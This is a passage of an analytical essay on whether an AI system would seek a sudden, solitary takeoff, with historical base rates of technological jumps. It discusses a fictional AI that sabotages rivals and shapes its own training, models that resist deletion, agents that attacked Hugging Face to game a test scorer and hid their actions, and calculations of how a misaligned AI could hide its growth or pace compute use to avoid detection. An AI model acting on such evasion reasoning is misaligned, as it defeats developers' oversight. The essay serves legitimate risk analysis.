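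Sable looks for power in other ways. It replaces a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release with one of its own design, sabotages rival companies' AI projects, and uses an engineered virus to make people dependent on it. It doesn't fully understand its own workings until three years after leaving the laboratory. It can then write a smarter version of itself that keeps its preferences, and it quickly becomes superintelligent.

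In this scenario, a single system dominates the world before it takes off, and its dominance causes the jump in its abilities. A reluctance to self-improve would therefore delay a discontinuity but do little to prevent a takeover.

According to quotations from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable also makes versions of itself that are smarter in narrow fields but "lobotomized so as to follow orders", which Gans's paperclip AI won't risk. One of these, a specialist in biomedicine, designs the virus. If a system can make obedient specialists like this, it can gain power through them without facing Gans's control problem. Earlier, Sable influences its own training. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers to some mathematical problems, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving them, and the training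 makes those thoughts more common in later versions.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to a critical review of the book, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an AI that couldn't improve itself much to show that their main argument didn't depend on a rapid takeoff. The story is not a forecast that AIs will be slow to improve themselves.

### Evidence from games and language models

Some people have explored this question through tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. One person involved in them recalled a game in which all the AIs were misaligned and more or less refused to take off because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences.

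This shows that people playing AIs can find Salib's reasoning persuasive, but it is weak evidence about real AIs. Steven Adler, in *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, describes playing the AI in a similar exercise and notes that a real superintelligence would probably have thought of better plans than his. The players also often already know the arguments about alignment. The starting assumptions matter too. In another exercise, the AI had the goals its developer intended but didn't trust the company's leaders. One participant thought that game was unrealistic because it started with an optimistic mix of AI values.

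Experiments on language models suggest that whether a system declines to improve itself may depend on what it regards as itself. Hao and Ho (2026, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*) gave five open models extra training on short dialogues about their identity. One version of each model learned to say that it was its weights, the numbers that training produces. Other versions identified with the running process, the whole family of related models, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgements, and so no instruction to protect anything.

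Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve or reject various changes. Models that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a plan to replace the weights and delete every copy. Models that identified with their family were 27 points more likely to reject ending the family, but 17 to 35 points less likely to reject the other changes. Models that identified with their goal described an identical copy as the same self in 80 percent of their answers, compared with fewer than 1 percent for the original models, and approved letting such a copy replace them 95 percent of the time, up from 47 percent.

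Salib assumes that an AI will judge a successor by the successor's goals. But a system that identified with its weights might refuse retraining even if its goals would survive, and one that identified with its model family might welcome a successor whose goals had changed somewhat. Hao and Ho also report that models which could identify with more than one system at once tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when they had control over it. Such models may be less reluctant to build successors than Salib expects, though perhaps more inclined to make the successors resemble themselves. However, these models were making choices in imagined situations, and a model that accepts a replacement in a short answer might behave differently over months of real research.

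In a simple test, Conitzer, acting as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so without further instructions, and when he asked it to improve the result, it tried many changes, apparently with some success. It showed no sign of reluctance. However, the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so it posed little threat to the AI.

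### Has progress levelled off?

AI progress did not plateau in 2026. Conitzer notes that companies are starting to pursue self-improving AI. He thinks AI already handles some of the work of creating the next model and greatly speeds up the process, although people still have to do other steps. AI's contribution to research has also grown, although measurements of the speedup differ.

This doesn't refute Salib, because his prediction applies only if AIs get to choose, and at present companies decide whether to train the next model. It is also debatable whether AI can yet do every cognitive task as well as an average person, which is the level he had in mind.

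So far, the abilities have appeared in an order that fits his account. Language models could explain the danger of a more capable AI before they could do much AI research, and they have improved at research while alignment remains unsolved. But he also expected AIs that understood the danger to avoid it, and there is little evidence that they do. A model may be able to explain an argument without applying it to its own work, like the agent that speeds up code without checking what the code is for.

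A fairer test would need a model that was good enough at AI research to build a more capable successor and free to refuse without its developer retraining or replacing it. If the model refused because the successor might not share its goals, that would support Salib's argument. If it built the successor without knowing how to preserve those goals, the plateau he describes would look much less likely.

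## Could a system choose how its takeoff goes?

In a comment proposing the incentive argument, steven0461 wrote that the first system able to create a takeoff had an incentive to "make sure" it was discontinuous. Even a system that wanted this and was willing to improve itself might lack the means. It would need enough computing power to improve quickly, enough time before its rivals started, good evidence that it was ahead of them, and freedom from anyone who might stop it. People control much of this, and the rest depends on rivals the system may know little about.

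### What a system would need

Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that leading AI projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware. A system normally gets only the share of this hardware that its developer assigns to it. Suppose a system could finish a takeoff in 10 days on all its developer's chips and would need proportionally longer on fewer. With 1 percent of the chips, it would need 1,000 days. It couldn't choose a sudden takeoff unless somebody gave it more chips or it took them without permission.

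Rivals limit how long a system can wait. If they start four months later on average, as in the simple model of lags used earlier, a system that spends three months preparing has only a 47 percent chance of still having no rivals when it finishes.

A system also can't easily know that it is first. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has already begun a takeoff, then looks for signs of one and finds nothing. That chance falls only to 44 percent if a rival could hide its takeoff 80 percent of the time, but to 9 percent if a rival could hide it 10 percent of the time. A system that can hide its own progress has to expect that others can do the same, so the conditions that favour a secret takeoff also make it harder to know who is ahead. Governments face this problem too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists measuring America's lead in AI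 as an open research question.

The developer might also stop the takeoff. *Continuity Assumptions*, a post about why AI researchers disagree, argues that when progress is continuous, even if steep, people watching the right measures can see them steepen and then slow or halt development. One commenter imagined a program that went from preschooler-level intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, and asked how continuity would help. The post's author replied that the developer would still be choosing to train it past human level, and could stop if its oversight was fast enough. Another commenter objected that the system might pretend to have levelled off. A third suggested that a steep climb is in practice the same as a jump once it is too fast for people to observe and react to.

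These limits conflict. A fast takeoff needs more chips, which makes it easier to notice, while a slow one gives rivals more time to start. In the example, suppose the developer has a 1 percent chance per day of catching a system that uses a tenth of the developer's chips, and that this chance rises with the square of the share of chips used. The table shows the system's prospects if rivals start four months later on average.

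| Share of chips | Length of takeoff | Chance that no rival starts first | Chance that the developer doesn't stop it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 days | 0.02% | 90% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 200 days | 19% | 61% | 11% |
| 10% | 100 days | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 20% | 50 days | 66% | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 20 days | 85% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The system does best using about a tenth of the chips and taking a little over three months, though even then it will probably fail. If rivals were two years behind on average, it would do best using about 4 percent of the chips and taking nine months. But if the developer had only a 1-in-10,000 chance per day of catching a system that used a tenth of its chips, the system would do best using about 90 percent of them and finishing in 11 days, with an 83 percent chance of success. Whether a system has a reason to hurry therefore depends partly on how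 closely its developer watches it, and a closely watched system may prefer to improve slowly even if it wants to end up without rivals.

### Real growth and visible growth

A system may have more control over what others see of its abilities than over how fast those abilities grow. Suppose a system scores 100 on a test and then gains 10 points a month, but shows a gain of only 1 point a month. After a year it could score 220, while observers believe it can score only 112. If it then uses its full ability, they will see a jump of 108 points, or nine years of progress at the pace they had been watching, even though its ability grew steadily throughout.

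Whether this takeoff is local depends on how much the system has really grown relative to its rivals, whether or not anyone sees a jump. If the rivals also started at 100 and gained 10 points a month, they would be at 220 too, and the apparent jump would only mean that the system had kept up. If they had gained 1 point a month, the system would have been far ahead for months before anyone noticed. Hiding its growth can indirectly help the system pull ahead, because rivals who see no threat have less reason to hurry, steal its methods or interfere.

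Holding back also has disadvantages. Developers tend to invest in their best models, so a system that appears mediocre may get fewer chips or be replaced by another model. It can't earn money or win allies with abilities it never uses, and once it uses them, people may notice. A system that needs more resources before it can take off may therefore have to reveal some of its abilities to get them.

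A company that keeps its best models to itself can produce the same apparent jump without any deception by its systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. Sarma and colleagues think the leading laboratories can measure this best, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. But a laboratory might not want to share its measurements, since they could help competitors, attract regulators or damage its reputation. The paper recommends that the industry agree on common measures, and that governments reconsider their plans if AI automates more than half of AI research.

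An outside observer can't tell from a jump alone whether the system grew suddenly, hid its growth or had an owner who kept it private. The system could have been responsible only in the first two cases, and sudden growth might have been an accident.

### Who chooses

A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend, would have the incentive most like the one steven0461 described. It would keep the benefits of taking off alone for its own goals. But it would also have the least control over its takeoff, because it would have to hide from its developer as well as everyone else. If its developer discovered its goals, it might lose both its chips and the goals themselves. It would therefore have reason to finish quickly or stay hidden, but the table shows that it may be unable to do both.

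An obedient system doesn't have to hide from its developer, and it can use as many chips as its developer will give it. But it has no reason of its own to want a local takeoff, so whoever gives it orders decides whether the takeoff is local. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first AI systems of human-level generality will probably be obedient, because the people in charge of AI projects tend to like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average, and because an AI that follows instructions may be easier to build than one with good values of its own.

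The post's author worries that once many people own such systems, if whoever attacks first usually wins, each owner will have a reason to tell their AI to hide, improve itself and take over before someone else's does. The least scrupulous owner would probably act first, since more ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction. If each owner has a 2 percent chance per year of giving that order, the chance that somebody gives it within a year is about 10 percent with five owners and 64 percent with fifty.

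One commenter found this inconsistent, arguing that if the first attacker can win and stop everyone else from building a rival AI, a well-meaning group could do the same before such systems spread. If stopping everyone else is too hard, the first attacker can't secure its victory either. The author replied that an early attempt might be possible but bloody and dangerous, so decent people might put it off until it was even bloodier and more dangerous. The author hoped that the first people to own such systems would instead agree on a worldwide halt, and added that the nuclear powers have avoided disaster so far, though there are only nine of them.

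If Paul Christiano is right, a company has less to gain from a solitary takeoff than an ambitious AI or state does. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, but did not think this plausible for smaller entities such as corporations. A company depends on suppliers, investors and a government that can seize its property. It may also want to advertise its progress to attract money and staff. It therefore has reasons to prefer a profitable lead to a hidden takeoff, although a company that expected its government to protect it might think differently.

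A state can keep secrets, give one project most of the country's chips and defend its data centres. In one of Barnett and Scher's scenarios, the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of AI development worldwide. To succeed, it would have to keep its lead in AI, avoid a war, turn that lead into a decisive advantage and avoid building a system it couldn't control. If it did build such a system, the AI would get the benefits of the state's decision to hurry.

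The party with an incentive to take off alone isn't always able to do so. A misaligned AI wants the benefits for itself but may control few resources. A state has far more, though it may not keep what it gains. The AI might therefore do best to encourage its owner to race, since it could then take off quickly on chips the owner had willingly provided, without revealing its own goals.

### How rivals might respond

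In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would start with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. MAIM would stop a dangerous project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people.

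The threat of sabotage can discourage a takeoff or speed it up, depending on how fast rivals can respond. Suppose they need 60 days to detect a takeoff and sabotage it. The owner of a project that needed at least 200 days would expect to lose it, and so would have a reason not to start. If a project could finish in 50 days, its owner would have a reason to go as fast as possible. Regular inspections that cut the response time to 20 days would give both owners a reason to hold back.

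Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection by David Abecassis that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. They reply that most projections give months to years. They also suggest setting earlier limits with wider safety margins and enforcing them through inspections. The dispute is partly about how fast AI can improve itself, so evidence for a fast takeoff is also evidence against relying on this kind of deterrence.

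Rivals may also miss a takeoff, or mistake other activity for one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or design could matter just as much. His example is R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which cost considerably less to build than leading American models and surprised senior US officials. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might think China was racing towards superintelligence.

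False alarms could be common even if spies were fairly good. Suppose one in ten large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that a warning sign appears in 90 percent of those projects but also in 30 percent of the rest. A state that attacked every project showing the sign would hit three ordinary projects for each bid for dominance.

Arnold fears that each side would then want to strike first. A state that expects to be attacked once it appears close to superintelligence may attack its rival before then, and the rival can reason the same way. A state could also try to look less advanced than it is to avoid sabotage, which would make everyone less sure what the others were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than their proposal. They think clearer warnings and inspections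 would reduce the danger.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not persuade it to stop. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to a state, and losing its project is worth 0, whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys the project. Racing is then better than stopping at any chance of success. If a failed race also led to a conflict worth −50, the state would need a chance above 33 percent. If stopping also earned it a share of AI's benefits worth 40, it would need a chance above 60 percent. In this example, deterrence works better when states are also rewarded for stopping.

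Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would help even if a state kept racing. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. They think the threat could also push the state towards safer methods, if rivals reserved their harshest sabotage for an intelligence recursion.

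Protecting AI projects from sabotage could make deterrence unstable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage would slow both sides down, but only while covert sabotage still works. If projects become very resistant to it, missile attacks may be the only threat left. Barnett and Scher expect stability only while AI projects stay visible and vulnerable. The projects' security would have to be strong enough to keep AI out of terrorists' hands, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another. A technical advance that let projects use far fewer chips could end this balance, because smaller projects are easier to hide and harder to attack.

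Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the advantage of finishing first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over an all-out race. A related RAND analysis suggests that firms or countries that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if they are slightly better at managing risks and recovering from failures. A state that believed it could survive coming second would have less reason to rush or to attack whoever was ahead. But resilience wouldn't reassure that state if the first system to take off could quickly disable everyone else's defences.

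All these proposals mainly address governments. A misaligned AI would have to consider the same threats, since destroying a data centre would also destroy any copies of the AI running there. But rivals couldn't bargain with the AI if they didn't know it was making the decisions, and its developer couldn't promise restraint on its behalf. Deterrence might then give the AI another reason to hide, and a reason to spread its copies across many places before acting visibly.

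### The evidence from 2026

People still direct AI research at the leading companies, according to the companies. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic reported the same month that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research in August, under human supervision.

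A system in this position doesn't choose its takeoff, because people decide which projects get chips and what the research is for. That doesn't guarantee that people control the takeoff, though. As AI does more of the work, developers may know less about how the work is done, and a system could influence its successors through thousands of technical decisions that nobody checks. The companies' statements about who sets the goals don't rule this out, because the companies would probably say the same thing if a system were also quietly doing something else.

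In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its latest models, including one it used only internally, on a set of cybersecurity problems. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated on a message board that the company hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to conceal some of their actions.

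Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents behaved up to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the program that scored the test. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems as intended, and were trying to get the program to accept them. OpenAI likewise described the attack as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test.

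The incident shows that hundreds of agents can work together without permission, which matters for a takeoff by a closely related set of systems. But they were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests they were trying to start a takeoff or keep one to themselves. The incident would be evidence for the fourth premise only if the agents had seen more than one way their abilities could grow, understood that a sudden takeoff would leave them ahead, and chosen it for that reason. OpenAI had also set the conditions, giving some of the agents far more computing power for reasoning than its public products get. It found that they behaved worst when they had a great deal of this computing power and a task that might be impossible.

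The timing is better evidence of how free the agents were from interruption. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI got an internal alert on 19 July and found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, a week after the attack had peaked.

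A week-long takeoff could have finished before OpenAI knew about it. But the target noticed the attack and contained it first, so OpenAI's delay doesn't show that nobody could have interfered. A system that took off by breaking into other companies' computers would face many defenders besides its developer, while one that stayed within its developer's data centre might face only the developer. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since improved its monitoring of what its agents do and how they reason, so it might notice a similar attack sooner.

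Some heads of leading AI companies have also called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to accept such evaluators too. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

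These calls suggest that some developers would rather slow down together than race, which is the opposite of the incentive steven0461 described. But they come from people, so they don't show what an AI system would choose. A company may also want its rivals to slow down more than it wants to slow down itself, and a leader could support a general slowdown to preserve its lead. An agreement between companies could restrain a system that needs its developer's approval to get more chips, but it would do much less to restrain one that was improving itself without its developer's knowledge.

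## What earlier technologies suggest about sudden jumps

The incentive argument's last premise is that earlier technologies had no comparable chooser. This premise would be a weak reason to treat AI differently if large jumps have been fairly common, or if earlier inventors also wanted large jumps.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts tried to count sudden jumps in technological progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Researchers collected inventions that might have caused such jumps, chose measures that each might have improved, and gathered historical data. For every new data point, they calculated how many years of earlier progress it represented and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

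They call a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if they judge that the old trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point. Of the 38 trends they studied, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
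|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
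| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some famous inventions did not cause large jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate one in how much cotton a person could clean. The two AI trends in the survey had no jumps of ten years either. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. Both series end before the rise of today's language models.

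*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* counts two AI systems as discontinuities: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. One participant in a related discussion attributed AlphaGo's jump to a sudden increase in spending, which outsiders can watch for more easily than a new idea.

Steady progress can produce a sudden jump even if nobody intends one. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour. If it had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. When an aeroplane did cross, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest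 liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. An AI that got steadily better at research but made too many mistakes to work alone might cause a similar jump once it became reliable enough.

Grace also noticed that growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. With the ceramic superconductor, for instance, progress rose from about 0.4 to 5.7 degrees a year. If the pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a warning of faster progress, though Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that someone should check.

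### Which base rate?

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. One forecaster tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judging each after brief reading. Twelve seemed to have had big discontinuities. The forecaster guessed that about a third of these, or 8 percent of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. One of AI Impacts' researchers replied that some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. The forecaster nonetheless put the chance of a discontinuity in AI at about 30 percent, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment.

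The base rate also depends on whether a takeoff is defined by time or by progress. AI Impacts reports that the average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1 percent chance of one in a decade and 10 percent in a century. But such jumps made up about 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend. These figures suggest a base rate of 1 percent if a takeoff is a period of ten years, and 14 percent if it is a certain amount of progress, however long that takes. The second definition seems more suitable for AI, since a takeoff could pack a great deal of progress into a few years. However, both figures come from trends that AI Impacts chose for their jumps.

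The *Great Eastern* shows how much the choice of trend can matter. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small in fast-moving fields. If a measure of AI has been growing tenfold every year, a sudden 10,000-fold increase is a jump of only four years, too small for AI Impacts to count even as moderate. In explosives, a smaller increase equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A low base rate for 100-year jumps therefore doesn't show that a four-year jump in AI is unlikely, and a four-year jump might be enough to leave every rival behind.

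Yudkowsky objects that progress often looks smooth only in hindsight, once people know what to measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 two years or so later transforms society. Another critic of historical surveys suggested asking whether a change came too fast for other groups to respond, and wondered whether progress in large ships seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Whether others had time to respond is probably the better test for the incentive argument, but nobody has calculated a base rate for such changes.

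### Why AI Impacts makes no exception for AI

Before finishing the survey, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AI is especially likely to jump. It found none convincing but considered the question open. It usually replied that many other technologies share the feature said to make AI special, so the historical record already reflects that feature's effect. Like Barnett, it pointed out that positive feedback is common, and added that very few feedback loops have grown fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else.

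Another argument was that steady technical progress might cross a threshold where its value suddenly rises. AI Impacts replied with an example. Suppose a gun is a hundred times as useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second, and the best existing guns reach only 100. Manufacturers will spend almost a hundred times as much to build the faster gun and charge much more for it, so bullet speed will jump but value for money will hardly change. Nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, because they released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives but weren't clearly cheaper for the damage they did.

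None of the eleven arguments is about a system that wants a jump, so AI Impacts didn't directly assess steven0461's proposal. But its usual reply still applies if inventors have often wanted jumps too.

The review called the base rate "extremely low" when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the survey, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. In AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, she said she was probably missing some arguments, since many people who had thought about a local takeoff considered it fairly likely.

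### Did earlier inventors lack the incentive?

At least two of the ten jumps seem to have happened because someone decided to make them. Before the First World War's Paris Gun, no known gun had fired a shell higher than about one mile. The Paris Gun reached 25 miles, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could barely hit a target smaller than a city. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

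The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace found little explanation for the jump except that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. The ship's owners never filled its holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable.

Neither jump gave its maker much advantage. Each maker got an extreme result on one measure by sacrificing others, which may be the easiest kind of jump to make deliberately. In AI Impacts' survey, measures of a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. An AI company could similarly get a record score on one test by training a model for that test alone. A jump in general ability, which a system would need in order to take off alone, is probably much harder to arrange.

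A determined person can also bring a jump forward without making it much bigger. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, put in much of his own money and kept raising more after the early failures. Grace thinks he may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. But the jump would have been nearly as large without him, because a later cable would still have replaced ships that took over a week.

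Earlier inventors therefore had motives for making jumps, and some acted on them, so the premise is false if it is about inventors. It could still be true of the technologies themselves, since neither the ship nor the gun could influence its own design.

### The atomic bomb

The development of nuclear weapons is the case most like steven0461's argument. A state wanted a powerful weapon before its enemies had one, worked on it in secret and produced a jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old pace of two doublings in a thousand years, the 11 further doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years.

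Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump:

- They used a newly discovered source of energy, far more concentrated than any chemical one.
- The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.
- By the time scientists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale.
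- A nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

Physics, not secrecy, determined how far the first atomic bomb was above the old trend in explosive power. If the United States had published its methods as it went along, the bomb would still have been thousands of times as powerful as TNT, but other countries might have been only months behind. Secrecy helped determine who had the bomb and how long the American monopoly lasted.

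The government's wish to get ahead mattered too, since it brought in the money. But if a more peaceful world had built the same bomb 20 years later, the 7,000-year jump would have been only about 20 years smaller. The motive had a large effect on when the jump happened and who benefited, but hardly any on whether progress was sudden.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show that a jump can happen without a lasting lead. In 1986 researchers discovered one made from a surprising kind of ceramic, and a year later a related material worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero. That jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the 1986 discovery had set off a rapid series of others in similar materials, and by 1988 the record was about 125 degrees.

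The nuclear bomb is weak evidence that an incentive can turn gradual progress into a jump, because the Manhattan Project's scientists had no obvious series of steadily more powerful explosives to work through between TNT and the bomb. Better evidence would be a case in which an inventor could have advanced step by step but jumped ahead to gain a lead.

Yudkowsky thinks AI may resemble nuclear weapons in having no useful halfway stage. Christiano replied that people could have given excellent reasons in advance to expect nuclear weapons to be an exception, but he had seen no equally good reasons for AI. In a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger doubted that the small initial impact of most innovations tells us much about AI. He argued that an undiscovered algorithm that could do science as well as a person without enormous computing power either exists or doesn't,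 and he didn't see what the usual impact of innovations had to do with it.

Bensinger's point weakens the historical case against a jump, but it also implies that incentives have a limited effect. If such an algorithm exists, whoever finds it may cause a jump without intending to. If it doesn't, an incentive alone can't produce one, though a system that has the incentive might improve in secret and reveal the results all at once.

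### A firm that keeps its tools to itself

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to spend millions improving tools that help improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. He thought bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history had been large and sustained enough to substantially change the world economy's growth.

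On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed.

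In *Friendly Teams*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that Engelbart's tools didn't make his team radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubts that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart's failure to get far ahead of others is only a partial test of the UberTool plan. He never claimed that his team might take over the world, and he showed his inventions to the public instead of hoarding them. Yudkowsky thought rival AI projects with different values would be less willing to share their work than Engelbart was to share the mouse with other scientists. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that selling a new way of using computers takes marketing, business sense and luck. A secretive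 company with stronger managers might have done better.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had tried to keep everything to himself. If better tools make a team 50 percent more productive, and that lets it find further gains of 10 percent and then 1 percent, the team ends up about 67 percent more productive. That isn't nearly enough if the outside world has a thousand times as many people working on the same problems. The team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a percent.

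He thought the result would be different if UberTool were a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. If a company produces 1 percent of the progress it uses and becomes ten times as productive, it advances only 9 percent faster. If it produces 60 percent, it advances 6.4 times as fast. Engelbart's experience is good evidence about the first kind of company but much weaker evidence about the second.

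### Start-ups and crowded fields

Christiano expects large jumps mainly in fields where few people work. When many people compete for a valuable goal, they make the easy improvements quickly, and after that progress tends to be smooth. AI attracts huge amounts of money and talent, so on this view nobody is likely to find an enormous, easy improvement that everyone else has missed.

Yudkowsky pointed to start-ups that succeed where large companies have failed. He also cited Bitcoin, arguing that nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95 percent of the same ideas and a tenth as many transactions. Christiano replied that start-ups that make rapid, unpredictable technical progress are rare and account for a very small share of overall progress. Another participant thought people should count failed start-ups too. If start-ups as a group earned 100 percent a year while the rest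 of the economy earned 5, that would count against Christiano's view, but a return of 10 percent would look like ordinary compensation for risk.

How crowded a field is depends on where one draws its boundary. When the Wright brothers began, few people were building powered aeroplanes, but many were working on flight, including balloons and airships. After any jump, someone could describe the winner's approach as a separate, uncrowded field. One reply was that progress is naturally more uneven in a narrow field and averages out in a broad one.

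But an average can hide a large improvement in one important technology. If an army depends equally on 100 technologies and one of them becomes ten times as good, the average improves by only 9 percent. The army might still win the war because of that one technology.

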